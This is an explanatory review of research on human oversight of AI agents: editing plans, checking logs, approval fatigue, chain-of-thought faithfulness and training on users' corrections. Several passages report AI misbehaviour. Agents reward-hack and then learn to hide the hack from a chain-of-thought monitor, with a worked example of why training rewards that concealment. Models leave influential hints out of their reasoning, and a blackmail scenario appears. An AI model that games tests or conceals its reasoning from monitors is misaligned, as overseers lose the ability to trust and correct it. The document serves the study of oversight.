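Magentic-UI is an agent that lists its steps before it acts, and users can edit this plan before accepting it. They can also watch the agent use a web browser, and can take over the browser themselves. The agent asks for approval before it does anything it cannot undo. It ends with an answer and a summary of what it did.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use the system to work out whether a family should buy annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family has two adults and children aged five and two, and visits four times a year. A sensible plan would be to find the prices of passes and day tickets, multiply the cost of one visit by four, and compare the total with the price of the passes.

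Some mistakes would be visible in such a plan. If the plan compared the price of the passes with the cost of a single visit, the user could correct it. If it left out the five-year-old's ticket, she could add a step. Suppose, with invented prices, that adults pay $40 each, the five-year-old pays $30 and the two-year-old gets in free. Four visits cost $440, so passes costing $300 save the family $140.

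Now suppose the plan is right, but the agent cannot find the child's price and guesses $20. It reports a saving of $100, and the plan looks the same as before. Or suppose residents of Washington State get $5 off each paid ticket, and the agent assumes the family lives elsewhere. The true saving is then $80, but the agent reports $140. The user could have put her address in the plan, but only if she knew it mattered.

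In the study, the agent estimated the child's price in six of the 12 attempts. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three found the right answer. Only two users realized that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington. One happened to be watching at the right moment, and Magentic-UI prompted the other. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, although everyone could edit the plan.

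### What people's edits did to the plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* separated the effects of editing a plan and supervising its execution. Participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to carry out six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan. A second could check each action before the agent took it, and correct the agent or choose the action themselves. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

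The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| | No involvement | Edited plan | Checked actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Card payment (flawed plan) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed plan) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking (sound plan) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
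| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency exchange was the only task where editing clearly helped. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan could have split the step, and a tutorial had explained that rule, but about nine in ten of them still ended with a wrong result.

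In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and letting people edit it made them succeed less often. Across all the tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have deleted details that the agent needed. When people could edit, average plan quality fell slightly but reliably, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale.

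The agent had a sound plan for the trip to Japan but carried it out badly, often choosing an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing the plan could not fix this, but checking the agent's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to just over 20%. Even then, most people let the wrong itinerary through. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 attempts that began with a top-quality plan ended with a wrong result. In nearly all of these failures, the agent either got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce an action it could carry out.

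### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

Most participants trusted the flawed plans. In the currency task, 89% of participants with no involvement expected the plan to lead to a correct outcome, but it never did. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

*Plan-Then-Execute* counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted any other. About half of the judgements were calibrated in every group, so editing did not improve calibration. However, the measure is crude because it ignores whether the plan worked. The flawed plan for the card payment led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, yet people who trusted it counted as miscalibrated. For the trip to Japan, 81% of people with no involvement counted as calibrated because they trusted a top-quality plan, but it failed 94% of the time.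 The currency task is better evidence of overtrust because the plan was flawed and the outcome was always wrong for people who could not edit it.

This experiment is one of the few direct tests of whether editing increases trust, because everyone rated the plan whether or not they could edit it. People who could edit were less confident in the plan, and their general trust in the system was about the same as that of people who could not. They also found the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating. Editing did not cause the overtrust in this experiment, but it did not eliminate it either. Current agents are far more capable than this one, which was built on GPT-3.5, and would avoid many of its mistakes, so users would gain less from editing.

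People may examine a plan more carefully if the software asks them about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. Each task came with an AI system's plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

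Participants judged whether the work was ready to use, and most then answered questions about the plan before judging again. One group chose a step and considered what the system must have assumed to include it. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort, though participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Answering both kinds of question was no better. Participants could comment on the plan but not edit it. The draft always followed the plan, so the study tested only errors that a careful reader of the plan could find. A question about assumptions might lead the aquarium visitor to think of where she lives, but it would not show her that the agent had guessed a price.

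### Errors in the record of what the agent did

To catch a guessed price, the user has to look at what the agent did. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the same 12 people used Magentic-UI for two other tasks and missed small errors there too. One person ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. People found the logs long and repetitive, and some did not investigate even when they had doubts. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

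In a second study, the researchers tested three shorter ways of presenting the record with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants judged finished tasks, so they could no longer change the plan or the work. The first design was a flowchart showing the agent's main actions in order. The second explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, had a checklist of requirements for a correct answer and a list of the agent's assumptions.

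The reported percentages imply that people recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. But half the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable, which supports the ranking because the flowchart drew the most attention to the process. In the aquarium task, all four steps of the plan are reasonable, but the answer is still wrong if one of the prices is a guess.

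For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps in the log. Twelve new people compared it with the ordinary log on tasks that an agent using GPT-5 had already finished. When they identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall, they judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log.

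That difference amounts to two judgements out of 48, in which people using the ordinary log rejected right answers. The paper's figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence was barely statistically significant. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the rise. The display put one next to every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

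Several participants wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on their edits. The study did not test this, but it might have helped the aquarium visitor, who could have changed "not a Washington resident" and received a new answer.

### Judging the work by its plan

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. That finding comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which Passi also co-wrote.

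Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Five of the developers took a slightly different shortcut from the one in the later paper. They relied on the plan when they reviewed finished code, and took a good plan as a sign that the code was good too. One of the five had also seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Interviews cannot show how often this habit lets errors through, but the results from the trip to Japan suggest that it is risky.

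The developers put so much effort into plans because they found it easier to change a design than to change code afterwards. They also divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, which limited the damage from any one mistake. But they often could not tell in advance how much detail an agent needed. One said, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code."

Developers rarely watched the agent work once it had started. Correcting it partway through was unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Asking for a fix at the end created more work, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code, so the developer had to review all of it again.

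### How often users object in practice

Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that people consider plans more carefully than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something, and most single actions are routine and deserve approval.

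But people approve dangerous actions too. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Fatigue might explain why they caught fewer commands later in a session, which low stakes alone would not. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

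Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

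Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interrupting is also the only way for people who approve everything automatically to stop an action. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came from users who found Claude slow or thought it was doing too much. The data cannot show how many errors users missed.

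Claude Code also stops on its own. In 35% of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asks about a vague or incomplete request. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A question during the work can address an assumption that nobody could have foreseen when planning, such as whether a visitor qualifies for a discount the agent has just found. But this helps only if the agent recognizes that it is making an assumption. In the aquarium study, a prompt from Magentic-UI alerted only one of the 12 participants to the question of residency.

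## Does a language model follow the reasoning a user has edited?

Someone who adds a website to an agent's plan can watch whether the agent visits it. It is harder to tell whether a language model has used an edit to its chain of thought. If a user corrects a step and the answer improves, the model may have used the correction, or it may have ignored it and solved the problem again, in which case the user's control is illusory.

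Models tend to ignore an edited reasoning step when they can answer the question without it. They are more likely to follow it when the question is hard for them or has no right answer. But most of the evidence comes from experiments that planted errors in sound reasoning, whereas a user wants to correct reasoning that is already wrong.

A user who edits a model's reasoning needs to know whether the written reasoning influences the answer, whether it includes everything else that influenced the answer, and whether changing one step changes the later ones. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may follow every step it writes but never mention the hint that led it to those steps.

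### Testing whether the text matters

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several tests that researchers still use. In one example, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to choose the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four TVs. It reasons that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and picks that option.

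To test whether the model uses this reasoning, the researchers inserted a mistake by changing 24% to 20%, then removed the rest of the text and let the model continue. The mistake carried through to the answer, as the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The researchers also cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer at that point. If the model still picks 7.2% after reading only the first sentence, its answer did not depend on the rest. Another test reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning, to check whether the model depended on the phrasing. A later test replaced a single sentence, such as the one that multiplies the two percentages. The model wrote a different sentence in its place and finished the problem. The researchers repeated this many times to see how the answers changed.

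Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Inserting a mistake into the model's reasoning changed about 52% of its answers to algebra problems but only 7% of its answers to easy school science questions, averaged over where the mistake was inserted. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy on algebra from 28% to 43%, while its accuracy on the science questions was 96% with or without reasoning. How much reasoning improves accuracy doesn't fully explain how often mistakes change answers, because reasoning barely helped on a set of logic questions and mistakes still changed about 31% of the answers.

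### Influences the trace leaves out

A user cannot correct an influence that doesn't appear in the trace. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same kinds of hint and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Such rates can shift by about 13 percentage points depending on how the responses are classified, so small differences between models mean little.

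Which text the user can see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. Someone who edits numbered steps in a chatbot's answer, as *Co-CoT* proposes, would therefore miss many influences that appear only in the thinking.

Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning is at fault. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model questions with a note that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the professor, removed the note from the question, and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of the old reasoning. The more of it the model received, the more often it chose the professor's answer, usually without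 a sudden jump at any one sentence.

Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. These models often start checking their own work with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. A user who corrected one sentence of such reasoning would leave most of the bias in place. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the experiment shows how an unmentioned hint can affect reasoning but not how often this happens.

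### The few sentences that carry the most weight

Reasoning models produce long traces, and most of the sentences in them have little effect on the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces that averaged 144 sentences. They replaced each sentence and resampled the rest of the trace 100 times. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the answer more than calculations did.

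One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits, at four binary digits each, give 20. The multiplication is correct, but the leading 6 needs only three binary digits, so the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model started to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. A user who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing to correct in the first attempt, but telling the model to try another method could have led it to the right answer.

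If a user deletes a calculation, the model will usually redo it, because calculations often follow from the plan. Macar and colleagues found that models also tend to restate deleted ideas later in their reasoning, and that important planning statements were especially hard to remove. A user who deletes a bad idea therefore needs to check that it hasn't returned. They may also struggle to pick the right sentence to delete, since readers in Lim and colleagues' experiment often disagreed about which step mattered most.

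The type of model also matters. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), single steps were necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. Steps were necessary more often in some models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For example, 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's steps on school arithmetic were necessary.

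### What models do with a wrong step

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how models respond to altered reasoning. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, altered one step in each, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

| | School arithmetic | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
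|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The numbers in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters. The third model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, followed far fewer bad steps than the others on the two harder sets.

The difficulty of the problem mattered much more than the kind of error. When Jia and Mu changed a number, Gemma gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic with several steps. It made little difference whether the new number was off by one or was more than double the original. Changes near the start of a chain caused more wrong answers than changes near the end. The rates for hard reasoning may be too high, because human raters who checked a random sample of Gemma's responses found that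 it had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels.

When the answer stayed right, the model had either ignored the bad step or openly corrected it. Jia and Mu could not firmly separate the two cases. They had an AI system sort the responses, and the share it counted as silently ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave it.

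Models that reason at length are good at recovering from disruptions to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine of these models on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts and passages from Wikipedia into the reasoning, and the models nearly always reached the right answer. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy after five successive wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between them.

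Expressing doubt seems to help the models recover from altered reasoning. Right after an alteration, they wrote more sentences such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." When another model reworded the reasoning in a smoother style, expressions of doubt fell to about half their usual rate, and accuracy fell more consistently than it did after the planted errors. Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording did little harm, but they tested an older model that wrote only about four sentences per problem. A user who tidies up a current model's rambling reasoning could make the model less careful, even without changing any facts.

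Models sometimes recover from an error without showing the correction in their reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in reasoning about school arithmetic problems. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error stayed in their reasoning, and they corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. In one case, the reasoning arrived at $20, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18. A user who read that reasoning after making an edit would think her edit had led to $20.

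The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues found that when a model's unaltered reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right at most about one time in nine. Planted errors were probably easier to recover from because they were mostly in problems the models could solve, while the models' own errors occurred in problems they could not. So the high recovery rates for planted errors do not mean that a model can do without a user's corrections.

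### The same habit helps and harms

A model that repairs planted errors will also repair a user's mistaken edits, but it may override correct edits for the same reason. Suppose a user changes 24% to 20% in the Huhulian problem. If she misread the question, a model that checks it again and restores 24% corrects her mistake. But if she knows from a newer survey that the true figure is 20%, the same check would lead the model to discard the fact she was trying to add.

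*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) separately tests recoverability, a model's ability to get back on course after a misleading step, and guidability, its ability to use a helpful one. A good recoverability score alone would be little evidence of whether a model will accept a user's corrections.

Models accept some inserted steps after checking them. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, a model reached a correct step written by another model, wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Models are probably least likely to follow edits that contradict the question, like the newer survey figure.

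When a model overrides an edit, it probably hasn't detected that a person made it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four open-weight models. Without a warning, the models detected the changes no better than chance. Even when warned, they usually did only a little better, and they often failed to detect that the second half of their reasoning was missing.

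A sentence that a user edits in the reasoning carries no more authority than the model's own guesses. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed the same suggestion in different parts of a conversation. The model wrote "the user wants me to exclude Lincoln" when the suggestion was in the user's message, but "I should avoid Lincoln" when it was in the reasoning. This suggests that a user should put a new fact in a message, or that the software should mark it as the user's. Zhou and colleagues do something similar by highlighting the edited passage for the model.

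Jia and Mu's figures also give a rough idea of how much harm needless edits can do. In the earlier invented case of 100 answers, the user correctly repairs about 7 wrong ones and needlessly edits 8 right ones. If every needless edit added an error, and the model followed 64.5% of them, as Gemma did on hard arithmetic, she would spoil about 5 right answers. She would break even if the model followed about 5 of her 7 repairs. The real balance could be better, because hard questions would also leave more wrong answers to repair. At the 3.9% rate for school arithmetic, she would spoil almost no right answers, but a model that so rarely follows her errors may rarely follow her repairs too.

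### Steering a model with inserted sentences

Edits change answers most when a question has no single right answer. Hao and colleagues asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, like Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying to avoid that item, for example because pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out 56% of the time, and two Qwen models did so 86% and 93% of the time.

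A model can check 24% against the question, but it can't use the question to determine whether Einstein belongs on the list. Requests for advice also give the model little to check an edit against, so people who used Hippo to think about a difficult friend or ageing parents probably influenced its answers more than someone correcting a sum would. However, the inserted sentences told the models almost exactly what to leave out, and most user edits are less direct.

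Asking the model afterwards is a poor way to find out whether an edit worked. Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out. When the inserted reason was plausible, like the one about Einstein, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 35% of the time, the smaller Qwen model 14%, and the larger Qwen model 71%. When the models didn't acknowledge it, they mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields.

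An edit may have less effect if it uses wording the model would not have produced. Macar and colleagues tested this in a fictional scenario where a model acting as an agent could blackmail someone. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that raised doubts, ethical concerns or other options. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The effects were much larger when the model wrote several possible next sentences and the researchers kept one with the meaning they wanted, and in some cases this stopped the blackmail completely.

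However, when other researchers ran informal tests, including a similar blackmail scenario, inserting ready-made sentences at random points steered the models better than resampling did. They often inserted the text several times, which may account for part of the difference. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether users should write their own corrections or choose among continuations the model suggests. Choosing is limited because the model can't suggest a fact it doesn't have.

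Developers also use short edits to make models follow instructions about how to reason, but an edit may need repeating before it works, and it can then affect more than intended. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives the example of a model that should think in Chinese and answer in English. When the model starts thinking in English, the software replaces the first few words with Chinese and lets it continue, repeating this until the model keeps to Chinese. The model may then write its answer in Chinese as well, which requires another edit.

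### How much of the old text to remove

Where the user cuts the old reasoning can matter as much as what she writes. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by a small Qwen model at competition maths problems and cut each at ten evenly spaced points. The model then continued 16 times from each point, with no correction added. In the examples shown, it often succeeded from the early cuts, but beyond a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. A user who cuts before that point may therefore not need to write anything.

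Zhou and colleagues found that faulty traces usually have a sound beginning, a middle with clear errors and an ending that inherits those errors. Users mostly correct the middle, and some leave the ending unchanged because revising it takes effort. When the ending has a sensible method but wrong figures, the software can hide those figures from the model. In the bathroom problem, the model would still be given the instruction to multiply width by length but would have to recalculate the area.

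If a user corrects a step in a small model's reasoning but leaves the old answer in the last line, the model may repeat the old answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct worked solutions but changed the final line to a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a model with 14 billion in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. DeepSeek-R1, the model behind Hippo, is far larger and probably less prone to this error.

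Garcia found that errors in the last third of a solution cut one small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a stated answer, but by only 4 points when it didn't. So when a faithfulness test appears to show that a model relies on its final steps, the model may only be copying the last line.

### Editing a summary

Closed services show users summaries that omit most of what the model wrote. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning is about five times as long as the summary. The model that writes the summary is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the reasoning.

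Suppose the model wrongly converts 60 inches to 6 feet in its hidden reasoning for the bathroom problem, and the user sees only a summary stating that it converted the measurements and multiplied them. She cannot correct the wrong step because she cannot see it. If she adds a sentence with the right width to the summary, the hidden reasoning still contains 6 feet. The software can send her sentence to the model as a new message, but that is an ordinary follow-up prompt, and she cannot check whether the model used her figure.

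With an open-weight model, the software could replace the full reasoning with the edited summary. The edit would then reach the model directly, but the model would lose about four-fifths of its reasoning if the summary were as short as Claude's. It might also lose the expressions of doubt that help reasoning models catch errors, since these can seem unnecessary in a summary. And if the model that wrote the summary introduced the error, the user would be correcting a mistake that was never in the reasoning.

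## What happens when users' corrections are used for training?

A user who corrects a sentence in a model's reasoning changes one answer, but the next conversation starts with the same model. Developers can make a correction last by training the model on it. EluciDebug didn't need this step because its users changed the word weights directly, but a neural network has far too many weights to adjust by hand.

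Training image classifiers on corrections has stopped them from relying on misleading cues that made them fail on new images, although most of the corrections came from simulated users. Training on corrections to a chain of thought adds the risk that a model learns to write reasoning nobody objects to while still misbehaving.

### Penalizing a wrong reason

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on a set of photographs in which only those of horses had a source tag, a line of text in the bottom left corner. The classifier learned to identify horses by the tag. Its answers were often right, so a user who corrected only wrong answers might never have discovered the problem.

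In a simplified version, the classifier gives each picture a score of a·s + b·t, where s is 1 if the picture contains a horse shape, t is 1 if it contains the tag, and each is otherwise 0. It labels anything above 2 a horse. Training has produced a = 1 and b = 3. A tagged horse scores 4 and is labelled correctly, but an untagged horse scores 1 and is missed, and a tagged bus scores 3 and is labelled a horse. The training photographs include neither of these cases, so the classifier makes no errors in training, and ordinary training does little to change it.

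Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added such a reason to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −Σ y·log(ŷ) + λ₁ · Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

The first term is the usual error, which is large when the network gives a low probability ŷ to the right answer y. In the second term, A is 1 for every input x someone marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The fraction measures how much the network's log probabilities change when that input changes slightly. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small, and the two λ values set how much the added terms count.

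In the simplified case, the score rises by b when the tag appears, so marking the tag as irrelevant adds a penalty proportional to b², which is 9 here. Training can remove the penalty by moving to a = 3 and b = 0. The tagged horse still scores 3, the untagged horse now does too, and the tagged bus scores 0.

Choosing λ₁ is difficult because the usual method, trying several values and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy, fails if the test images contain the same false clue. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms roughly equal in size. If the penalty is much too strong, the network does no better than guessing.

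Users also can't express everything they know through the marks. Ross and colleagues cite a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor would want the model to treat asthma as a sign of higher risk, but by marking it as irrelevant, the doctor can only tell the model to ignore it.

### Turning a correction into new examples

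Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, made corrections of this kind part of a repeated exchange with a user, which they called explanatory interactive learning. In their method, CAIPI, the classifier picks an image, predicts what it shows and highlights the parts that mattered most to the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right answer. If the prediction is right but the highlighted parts are irrelevant, the user marks those parts. The system then retrains the classifier and repeats the cycle.

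CAIPI turns the marks into new training examples instead of adding a penalty. For a tagged horse, it might make three copies of the photograph, fill the corner of each with random pixels, and label them all "horse". The simplified classifier scores these copies at 1 and gets them wrong, so training has to raise a. The copies don't directly lower b, but the usual penalty on large weights would tend to shrink it once the classifier no longer needs the tag. Schramowski and colleagues mention the alternative of adding the tag to photographs of buses and cats.

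This approach works with almost any classifier, but the classifier has to be able to represent the user's rule. Teso and Kersting tested it on small coloured images that two rules could sort equally well. Corrections had little effect on a standard classifier that spread its weight over many features, but they clearly steered a second classifier, which tended to use few features, towards whichever rule the researchers chose.

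CAIPI may also select the wrong images for users to review. Systems like this usually select cases where the classifier has low confidence, but a classifier that relies on the tag will probably have very high confidence on tagged horses.

### What the corrections fixed

Researchers typically tested these methods on images with a false clue, which they then changed or removed. Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. Teso and Kersting did the same with pictures of clothing. Schramowski and colleagues used sugar beet leaf samples, some infected with a fungus. The samples lay on a nutrient jelly that reflected light differently under infected leaves, and the network used the jelly to recognize the disease.

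| Test images | Accuracy before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, misleading squares | 55% | about 96% |
| Clothing, misleading squares | 48% | 82% to 85% |
| Horses and four other classes | 78% | 73% |
| Leaves, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Leaves, background replaced | 50% | 82% |

Corrections helped greatly when the clue no longer worked, but the gain for leaves depends on what replaces the background. The table's figures come from filling the background with the average colour of whole images. When Schramowski and colleagues used the average colour of the background areas instead, accuracy rose only from 81% to 87%.

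The corrected classifiers scored lower where the clue still worked. This probably explains the result for horses, since the test photographs seem to have had the same tags. A user who judged her correction by the ordinary test score would conclude that it had made the classifier worse and might undo it. The people who edited film-review classifiers had the opposite problem, because the score on their screen rose but accuracy on new reviews did not.

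Some corrections only partly worked. The leaf network in the table used images that recorded many wavelengths of light. Schramowski and colleagues also tried to correct a second network, which used ordinary colour photographs, but no setting they tried made it ignore the background completely. The colour photographs contained less information about the disease, so the network had less to use in place of the jelly.

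### Who made the corrections

Real users supplied very few of these corrections. Ross and colleagues made their own, using the known positions of grey squares they had added. Teso and Kersting simulated a user whose marks were always correct and complete. The 17 students who answered their questionnaire about trust made no corrections, and neither did the 106 people in the later trust study by Schramowski and colleagues.

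The leaf experiment comes closest to real use. A plant biologist looked at the network's explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers then applied her rule to the images, so she made one expert judgement rather than many separate corrections. That judgement was easy for someone who knew that the disease is in the leaf.

Later work has involved people somewhat more. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) used corrections from skin specialists. Most experiments in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) used an automatic teacher, but in some, a person saw each image beside an altered version and decided whether to use the altered one for training. The researchers also included a teacher that decided at random,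 which is a useful control because extra altered images might improve a classifier even if nobody used judgement to choose them.

Simulated users skip the hardest part of the job, which is finding the false clue. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, many repair methods depend on someone already knowing what that clue is. Ross and colleagues offer some help with software that trains a network, then trains another that has to avoid the inputs the first one relied on, and so on. An expert can compare the networks and choose the one with the most sensible reasons.

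Schramowski and colleagues point out that the approach assumes both that the explanation reflects what the network does and that the user's feedback is right. With the two-rule images, Ross and colleagues made a network switch rules by marking as few as 50 images, 0.2% of the data, when every round of training included some of them. A few mistaken marks could presumably also make a network switch rules.

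### Training on a chain of thought

When Ross's penalty reduces a network's sensitivity to the tag, it changes the calculation that produces the answer. A model that writes a chain of thought, however, can change that text without changing how it produces its answer.

There are good reasons to train on reasoning steps anyway. In the bathroom problem, telling a model that 60 square feet is wrong doesn't show it where the mistake is, but marking the conversion of 60 inches to 6 feet as wrong does. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) reports a similar benefit from research at OpenAI. The researchers had one language model check coding agents' reasoning for reward hacking, which means earning credit by a trick instead of doing the task. When they included its verdicts in the agents' reward and trained only lightly, the agents became more capable and better behaved.

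With more training, the agents learned to hide their intentions. They still hacked often, though less than before, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the hacking.

An invented example shows why this can happen. A coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. A trick that makes the tests pass always earns 1. The developers then subtract 0.8 points whenever the agent's reasoning mentions the trick. An agent that uses the trick and mentions it now earns 0.2, less than honest work, but an agent that uses it without mentioning it still earns 1, so training favours leaving the trick out of the reasoning.

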